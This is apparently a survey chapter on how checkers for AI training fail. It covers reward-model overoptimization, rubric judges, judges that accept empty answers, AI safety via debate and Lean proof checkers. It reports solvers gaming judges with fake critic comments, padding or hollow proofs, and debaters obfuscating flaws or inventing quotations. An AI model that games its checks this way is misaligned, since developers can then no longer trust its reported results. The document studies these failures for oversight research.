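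Suppose p is 1% and the developer has 50,000 comparisons. The data term is ln 1,001, or 6.9, so the gain can't exceed 3.7σ, and moving further than 6.9 nats doesn't raise this limit. With 100 times as many comparisons, the useful distance grows to 11.5 nats, but the limit rises by less than a third, to 4.8σ. Buying more preference data is therefore an expensive way to make a reward model withstand more optimization.

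To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 preferences from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling achieved with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, and a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%. The first curve fit clearly better only for the larger reward models. Curves based on M or its square root fit much worse. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the preferences.

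This good fit is slightly surprising, because the proof assumes that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the quality of others. Real reward models generalize, and the test used prompts they hadn't seen. The formula gives only an upper limit and, unlike the 2022 laws, doesn't predict how much quality a solver loses by optimizing too far.

### Judges that follow a rubric

A reward model's number comes without reasons. A language-model judge can instead follow a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights. For a question about a medicine, the rubric might give 5 points for the right dose and 3 for mentioning a dangerous interaction, and list one fault with a weight of 2, advising the patient to stop treatment. An answer that gives the dose, leaves out the interaction and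 avoids the fault gets 7 of 10 points, or 0.7. (An empty answer would get 0.2, because it avoids the fault too.)

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives the most detailed record of what happens when a solver trains against such a judge. The solver was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the prompts were medical and scientific questions. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had no influence on the training. Otherwise identical runs used either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel more often.

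Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. The table shows the share of new credits that were wrong.

| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

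Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science criteria. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since a judge that makes random mistakes will give some wrong new credits at every step even if the solver learns nothing. The rise during training is better evidence and suggests that the solver was learning what this judge overvalues. Larger solvers, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed nearly the same rise on the medical questions.

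On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the solver trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved until step 200, when it scored 0.293, but by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still rising at the end of training, when it reached 0.316. The better judge costs considerably more to run. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in a survey of about 150 checkers for robots, where cheaper and more frequent verdicts generally revealed less about the task.

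The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, counted statements that the answers didn't contain, or accepted content that was only roughly on topic. These shortcuts therefore work less often against a stronger judge, but each still works sometimes.

GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end of training, or very nearly, so a developer who watched only those scores would not have known when to stop. Having a panel of three leading models grade every criterion gives a better signal but is expensive. The researchers found a cheaper signal in the solver's own probabilities. They had the solver write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the solver got better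 at the task. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

### When the rubric leaves things out

A perfect judge can still reward the wrong answer if the rubric omits something important. In the same study, the panel of three models compared the medical solver trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The panel preferred the trained solver on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained solver's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

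The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% depended on the answer being accurate or free of faults. A rubric can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. Over the training run, the solver met more of the content criteria (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others, while its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. This fits Wang and Huang's economic model, which predicts too little effort on whatever goes unmeasured. However, the study didn't test the explanation by changing the rubrics.

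A better judge helped here too. In both subjects, overall quality fell less than half as much with GPT-OSS-120B as with GPT-4o-mini. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three quarters of their weight rewards content, so the rising HealthBench score is weaker evidence of better medical answers than it seems.

Adding another relevant-looking sentence takes a few tokens, whereas making sure it's true may take research. If the rubric gives the same score either way, the shortcut takes less work even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

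### Judges that accept nothing at all

Some judges accept answers that contain no solution at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that they noticed this failure when a training run collapsed. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter model, had to compare each answer with a reference solution. During training, the solver's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and no longer contained any reasoning or result, but the judge kept accepting them.

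They then tried ten very short, empty answers on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time on average, GPT-4o about 10% and Llama-3-70B 66%. Larger judges were often easier to fool than medium-sized ones, and neither asking a judge to reason first nor taking a majority vote was a reliable defense. These models are now old, but the results show how little effort an exploit can take. Fooling Llama-3-70B took about one and a half attempts on average, each a few tokens long, and the same text worked on many questions.

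The repair also took little work. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the opening sentence of each, labeled them as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Judges trained on the combined set accepted almost none of the empty answers and agreed with human graders as well as before. None of the ten test answers was in the training data, but they resembled the added opening sentences, so the result doesn't show how well the new judges would detect a different kind of trick.

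A solver can also give a judge too much to read. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which agents use simulated phone apps to do things like send messages and book rides. Fixed rules check details such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges free text. On 450 hand-labeled runs, 99% of the passes this combination gave were correct, compared with 53% when a language model judged everything. The researchers then used the checker for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts, the agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complicated code. The messages contained no useful information, but the code overwhelmed the judge, which passed them.

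Adding a general check on the message's style stopped this cheat, and the researchers saw no reward hacking in later runs. Their 99% figure comes from agents that hadn't trained against the checker, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### When judging is close to guesswork

In the cases so far, a better judge could recognize the mistakes, but for some tasks no reliable judge exists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and rated the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

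Other researchers' ratings agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. A stricter method gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, improving from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. Because there are so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

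Part of the problem is a bias that a solver could exploit. Claude Opus had written each proposal in response to a question, and the judges focused on how well the proposal answered it, even though their instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs that shared one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. A solver trained against such a judge might well learn to echo the question instead of improving its ideas. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

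The human choices aren't a reliable standard either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A reader of the online *TASTE* post calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals labeled with conference reviewers' soundness scores, but sound methods are only part of what makes a proposal worth pursuing.

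A weak judge lowers the cost ratio even if nobody exploits its biases. Suppose a careful proposal costs $100 to write, a superficial one costs $1, and a judge that compares them picks the careful one 60% of the time. If solvers can keep trying, a win costs about $167 with careful proposals and $2.50 with superficial ones, so the cost ratio is 0.015. A judge that is right 77% of the time raises the ratio only to 0.03. A real judge would probably reject a $1 proposal more easily than the ones in TASTE, but the two costs become equal only at an accuracy of 99%.

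## Debate between models

A weak judge might do better if someone showed it exactly where an answer goes wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving this job to a second model that gains by finding the error. Their game has five steps:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer.
3. The models take turns making short statements, which can defend their own answer or attack the other one.
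4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training teaches both models to win.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now just has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, instead of weighing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali.

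In a debate, the opponent is part of the checker. A false answer passes if the opponent fails to expose it, so the exploit cost depends on how much effort the dishonest debater puts into a false case, how much effort the honest debater needs to find the flaw, and how much the judge can check. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They add that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

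### What perfect debaters could settle

Irving and colleagues also asked which questions a debate could settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only easy questions. If one model supplies an answer, the judge can also handle problems like sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn lets it handle harder problems. The researchers proved that with enough turns, and if both sides play perfectly, a debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

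Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds of simple arithmetic and one test. The fastest counting method they cite would need around 2^500 steps.

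According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), if an efficient debate can decide a problem, the number of judge queries needed grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

But Bob can't say which half is wrong unless he knows the right counts, and the theorem doesn't limit the computation he can use to find them. Irving and colleagues deliberately left both debaters' computation unlimited because they wanted to know whether human supervision would hold back an arbitrarily strong model. They present the result as an analogy, not a forecast of what trained models will do. The theorem therefore limits the judge's computation but leaves open how the computation needed to lie compares with the computation needed to refute a lie.

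### A flaw that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), they report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Both sides may know that the conclusion is false, but neither can say which step is wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

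Suppose an argument depends on all 1,000 of its steps, and exactly one is wrong. The judge has time to check one step. If the honest debater knew which step was wrong, it could point the judge there, and the judge would catch the flaw every time. Since the debater doesn't know, it can only pick a step at random, and the judge misses the flaw 99.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 steps.

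The judge also learns almost nothing from the check about whether the argument is sound. If sound and flawed arguments are equally common, finding one correct step raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.025%. The judge cannot simply side with a debater who claims that the argument has a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater can claim the same about a sound argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

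Factoring gives a cleaner example. A quick test shows that RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits, is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but reliably identifying the false one at every step would amount to factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this case would fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is hard. They found no comparable explanation for the honest debater to give in the physics questions.

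They also give a recipe, and it is cheap. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. It argues that this claim supports its answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims will include about five false ones, and false premises make a false conclusion much easier to defend. At no point does the debater need to know which claims are false. (Barnes and Christiano publish worked examples, but no success rates or times, so nobody can calculate an exploit cost from their experiments.)

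They conclude that a debate between limited debaters can establish little more than what the honest debater could verify with its own computation. An argument can be trusted only if it is short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many of them. If 250 of the 1,000 steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, checking one step at random would catch a false conclusion at least a quarter of the time. Later protocols use both kinds of argument.

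### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a debate in which one debater must write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other debater names a step that it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step example, the honest debater goes through the steps one at a time, predicts what a human would say about each, and finds the flaw after at most 1,000 checks. It then names the flawed step for the judge to check.

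Their theorem covers any question that can be settled by a procedure of T steps, some of which require a human judgment. The honest debater always wins, whichever side it is on, using computation that grows as T × log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computation. The number of human judgments the debate needs doesn't depend on T. This version relies on cross-examination, in which a debater or the judge can question separate copies of a debater that can't see the rest of the exchange, so a liar risks contradicting itself.

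Under these assumptions, no amount of computation can get a false answer accepted, so the cost ratio is infinite. The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the procedure. However, if the answer has to be discovered, as a plan does, the solve cost may be much higher than the theorem suggests, because the theorem takes the answer as given and counts only the work of justifying it.

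Because people disagree, the same paper also has a version in which human answers are partly random. This version further assumes a limit on how strongly the final result depends on individual judgments. If the probability of a "yes" shifts by at most δ on every human question, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K × δ. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgments grows as K². When the result depends heavily on individual judgments, K can be as large as T, and the judge would need more judgments than if it checked every step.

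Even a constant number of judgments can be large. In the protocol as written, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 judgments, or about 20 million when K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues presumably chose these numbers to keep the proof simple, and a practical version could use far fewer judgments.

The more serious limitation is the length of the written argument. A model may reach an answer by a short route that no person could follow, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version a human can judge may be too long for the model to produce. The theorem also assumes that the debaters predict human judgments accurately and that those judgments are right, apart from random variation. If people consistently misjudge some kind of step, a dishonest debater can exploit that error.

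### Prover-estimator debate

A debate has to explore only part of an argument to avoid writing everything out, so a flaw can again stay hidden. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the opponent's task. A model called the prover divides its claim into a few subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination, rather than find a false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It divides that subclaim further, and the process repeats until a human can judge what is left. The prover earns a larger reward the further off the estimate is, but only if it named the right direction.

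In the 1,000-step example, the estimator can say that exactly one step is false and give each step a 0.1% chance of being the one. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be true, but the argument as a whole is certain to fail. To profit, the prover has to find a step where this estimate is badly off. If it picks a true step, the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points and the prover earns almost nothing. The dishonest side now has to locate the flaw. (A real debate would reach the 1,000 steps through several rounds, because the theorem works only if each round has few subclaims.)

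The theorem depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. Suppose an argument claims that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of the studies do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the supporters lost their majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps of an argument being correct, ρ is 1,000.

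For a debate with d levels of division and q subclaims at each, the theorem has two parts:

- **The prover is honest.** If it can answer every subclaim and its argument has stability ρ, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computation the estimator uses.
- **The prover may be dishonest.** For any prover, some estimator keeps its average payoff to at most its share of correct answers divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η.

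The estimator in the second part needs on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d² ÷ η² operations, where n is the length of the question and each operation may consult a model like the prover. This effort grows quickly with the number of subclaims and levels, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it "comparable" to the prover's. Going from three subclaims to six multiplies the bound by 1,024. The error η must be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or it would hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers. With ρ = 4, each additional level therefore multiplies the bound by at least 16.

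The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. The theorem bounds only the computation needed to use a good estimating strategy once it has been found. Whether training can find one has to be tested experimentally.

The protocol also fails on arguments that are correct but fragile. If an honest prover has only a 1,000-step proof, a dishonest estimator can assign the same 0.1% doubt to each step, and the prover gains little by refuting it. The protocol is then safe but useless. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending such claims to a proof checker and keeping debate for questions where evidence accumulates. Their guarantee also holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the paper defined stability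 in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

### How many checks a fragile argument needs

Three of the researchers behind that correction have since found a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, without needing to know which subclaims are false, he draws one at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

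If Alice's answer is wrong, each draw has a chance of at least 1/ρ of selecting a false subclaim, so a debate with d levels exposes her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. The table shows the consequences for three arguments, if the rules permit all of them.

| Argument | Chance that one debate exposes a false answer | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps, all essential | 0.1% | 2,995 |
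| A majority of 99 studies, two thirds in favor | 25% | 11 |
| Three levels of such majorities | 1.6% | 191 |

The three-level argument rests on up to 970,299 claims, so 191 checks are far less work than checking every claim. But a single debate would barely discourage lying, since a false answer could survive 98% of the time. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every debate, so a designer can require an answer to survive all 191 debates without lowering the honest solve rate. A false answer then passes at most one time in 20, so its exploit cost is at least 20 times the cost of one attempt.

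Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only use human judgment by asking questions and receiving answers. To be right with probability 1 − ε, the judge's side needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d questions. For the 1,000-step argument and a 5% error rate, that is 900 questions, or nearly one per step. Changing the protocol's rules therefore can't fix this kind of obfuscated argument unless the assumption about human judgment changes too.

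This protocol also improves on prover-estimator debate in that its guarantee holds for every individual question and honesty is Bob's best policy whatever Alice does, whereas the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover's. But all of these guarantees cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with accurate statements chosen to convey something unrelated to the question.

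### Experiments with judges

In the first experiment, a toy version of debate, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarizes the later experiments with language models. Khan and colleagues (2024) used questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and found that debate beat consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer. Much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, because the advantage shrinks when the judge can read it too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains. Consultancy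 was also a weak baseline in some of these comparisons, because the consultant often had to defend an answer it would not have chosen.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. They measured skill with Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. They report that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ratings, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen model became stronger.

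In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues did not force the models to defend assigned positions. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They measured the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised this average by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect for the other two. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

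The critic was useful only if it could assess solutions better than the judge alone and the judge checked what it said. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31% when a critic took part. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. More encouragingly, the debates did not need further rebuttals, because the critic's opening statement provided the whole benefit.

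Human judges may benefit more from debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models, all using debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected their judgments after debates, and those who had been less confident improved more. The effects on weaker models ranged from significant improvements to lower accuracy.

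### Training models to debate

A judge that does well on ordinary debates may still fail once models train against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash trained as both solver and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. If six of the eight verdicts sampled for a solution favored the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. They used answer keys to measure the results, but not in this training.

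In a comparison run without a critic, the solver learned to cheat by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, these tricks didn't become common, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, only slightly higher than the 72.6% without one, and a run trained on the answer key reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

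The critic could cheat as well. In early runs without word limits, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by taking away its written reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the normal judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections.

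Two further tests concern the cost of honesty. In one, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to roughly its usual peak. They suspect that solving the problems was the easier way to win. But accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the recovery can't be attributed to debate. In the other test, they used the answer key to train a critic. It learned to recognize wrong solutions well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. An honest debater can therefore face a high cost even after finding the flaw.

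Debate training also takes more compute than training with a judge alone. The solver and critic share each batch of training examples, the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and accuracy took more steps to reach its peak.

### What a win rate leaves out

None of these experiments compares how much effort an honest and a dishonest debater each need to win. Elasky and colleagues came closest to controlling for effort. On the programming problems, they added a second consultant so that consultancy used as much computation as debate, but this didn't close the gap between the two. But this compares two kinds of checker, and the wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes by models that nobody had told to deceive.

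Researchers usually report judge accuracy or win rates instead. A win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer, so 50% means the two sides are equally persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) compares models' win rates when they argue for and against what they believe. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) measures a model's skill by its win rate against other versions of itself, and finds that more skillful debaters led to more accurate judges. But a high win rate can also come from exploiting the judge, as with the critic that won by writing at length.

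If an honest debater beats a dishonest one with probability w, the k/p formula gives

cost ratio = w/(1 − w) × (cost of a dishonest attempt ÷ cost of an honest attempt).

Suppose the honest side wins 80% of the time. If both sides spend $1 per debate, a dishonest win costs $5 on average and an honest win costs $1.25, so the ratio of dishonest to honest cost is 4. Obfuscated arguments force the honest debater to spend more than the dishonest one to find the flaw. If it has to spend $6 per debate, each honest win costs $7.50 and the ratio falls to 0.67, even though the win rate is the same.

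Two debaters running the same model can still use different amounts of compute, because one may need to think for much longer. Word limits like those of Kenton and colleagues don't equalize compute, since they restrict only what the judge reads, not the hidden reasoning a critic uses to look for the flaw. A direct test would give the dishonest debater a fixed number of tokens, including hidden reasoning, and increase the honest debater's allowance until it wins half the debates. Repeating this with longer arguments would show whether the number of tokens needed to refute a lie grows faster than the number needed to tell one.

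## Proof checkers

If one step of a 1,000-step argument is flawed, a judge that can check only one step will usually miss the flaw. A proof checker examines all 1,000 steps, but the solver has to write every step in a formal language, including those a mathematician would consider obvious.

In Lean, the solver starts from a formal statement, such as "a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b", and writes a list of commands called tactics, which each try a method of proof, such as induction. Lean runs the tactics to build a complete proof in a much simpler language, and the kernel checks that proof against the stated theorem. Even large tactics full of bugs are safe to use, because the kernel rejects any wrong step they produce.

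Proof checkers protect well against honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead the user, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. A worthless proof can still pass if the formal statement doesn't express what its author meant, if the software around the kernel misreports the result, or if the kernel has a bug.

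### Proving the wrong statement

In Lean's natural-number arithmetic, 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing any number by 0 gives 0. The familiar identity "a − b + b = a" is false when a is 2 and b is 3, because the left side equals 3. Someone who translates a problem into Lean without noticing these conventions may produce a statement that is impossible to prove or far too easy.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on 10,318 problems from 13 versions of five popular benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. These may include false alarms, but in 398 cases a machine-checkable certificate confirmed a serious defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. All these totals count some problems several times, because many of the versions are copies of one another. More than half of the certified defects came from ProverBench,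 which has 325 problems. Most of those defects seem to involve axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof and that a solver may be able to cite instead of proving anything.

Contradictory assumptions make a problem trivial, since anything follows from a contradiction. In an early version of one CombiBench problem, a condition meant to pick out the smallest period of a sequence could never hold, so a solver could prove the theorem without doing any of the intended mathematics. A solver can also exploit a flaw in a formal statement without looking for one. The formal statement of a problem by Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online collection, was weaker than he had intended. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody noticed the mistake until Harmonic's AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof.

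For this kind of cheat, the exploit cost is the effort needed to prove the wrong statement. That can be almost nothing, but the cheat rarely helps with any other theorem. A mistake in the statement can also make a problem unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 problems with certified defects of this kind, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, by contrast, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of mistake could have a plausible average score while being wrong about many individual problems.

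A model can find these mistakes cheaply, but people have to confirm them. In a test on 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of them for less than $7. Only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a human reviewer would have to read about four warnings for every real error.

Tasks that leave part of the statement to the solver are even harder to protect. Suppose a task asks the solver to settle a conjecture by filling a blank with "true" or "false" and proving that the conjecture is equivalent to what is in the blank. The solver can put the conjecture itself in the blank and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Reservoir's *Comparator*, a page in Lean's package index, gives this example with the Riemann hypothesis and recommends that a second checker, possibly a person, always review such answers.

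### When the software around the kernel misreports

Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" for unfinished parts of a proof. A file containing "sorry" still compiles, but with a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, a search command called apply? sometimes left such a gap without triggering the warning. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

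A later audit found many more. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on 659 university competition problems from PutnamBench. They either sampled complete proofs or used a tree search that breaks each problem into smaller goals. They then used Lean to list the axioms behind each successful proof, which exposes any hidden "sorry".

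| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with a real proof | Problems with a hollow proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 9 | 4 |
| Sampling | 128 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 25 | 19 |

With sampling, four times as many attempts produced one more real proof and four more hollow ones. These are small numbers from single runs, but they suggest that the model ran out of easy problems faster than it ran out of opportunities to cheat. Nobody had told the model to cheat. Two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, produced no hollow proofs in the same environment, so the flaw was easy for one prover to exploit but apparently not for the others.

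Even DeepSeek's model couldn't use the bug on every problem. Out of 200 physics problems, it tried something resembling the trick on only one, and none of its attempts at that problem compiled. Vamshi and Yang suspect that it didn't know the formal physics well enough to write the surrounding code. How hard this cheat was to use therefore did depend on the task.

Listing a proof's axioms takes one extra line of code. The usual test, which compiles the proof and searches its text for the word "sorry", missed every hollow proof in the table.

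The list of axioms also shows whether a proof used native_decide, a riskier shortcut. This tactic settles a statement by running compiled code and accepting the result, which is much faster than having the kernel work through the calculation. But the proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on every function that the code calls. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition in an extreme case. This led to a contradiction, and Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean's editor marking the theorem as proved. Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, so the discovery may have taken little effort. Anyone who listed the axioms would have seen that the proof relied on compiled code.

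### Comparator

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. Mathematicians use them to write new tactics, but a malicious program could change what the theorem appears to say or tamper with the results. In a May 2025 post on a Lean discussion forum, Rute (2025) called for a secure judge that might occasionally reject a valid proof but would never accept an invalid one. The organization that develops Lean later released such a judge, called comparator.

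Comparator takes two files. The challenge file, written by someone trustworthy, contains the theorem without a proof. The solution file comes from the solver. Comparator then works through these steps:

1. It builds both files in a sandbox, which limits what any program in them can do.
2. It exports the results as plain data, leaving behind the programs that produced them.
3. It checks that the theorem in the solution, including every definition it relies on, matches the one in the challenge.
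4. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported proof through Lean's official kernel, and optionally through a second kernel called nanoda.

This resembles the separation that Zeng and colleagues used for test programs, where only selected files left the agent's container. The export step matters because compiled Lean files can contain data that no legitimate Lean program would produce. In January 2026, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) presented a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem based on a malformed number. The proof passed two older checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, which read compiled files directly. Comparator rejected it because exporting the file turned the malformed number into an ordinary one, and the proof no longer worked.

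Someone who uses comparator still has to trust the sandbox, comparator's own code, the challenge file and at least one kernel.

### Kernel bugs in 2026

The most serious kind of bug lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition. Anything follows from False, so about one more line turns such a proof into a proof of any statement. Logicians call such a system unsound.

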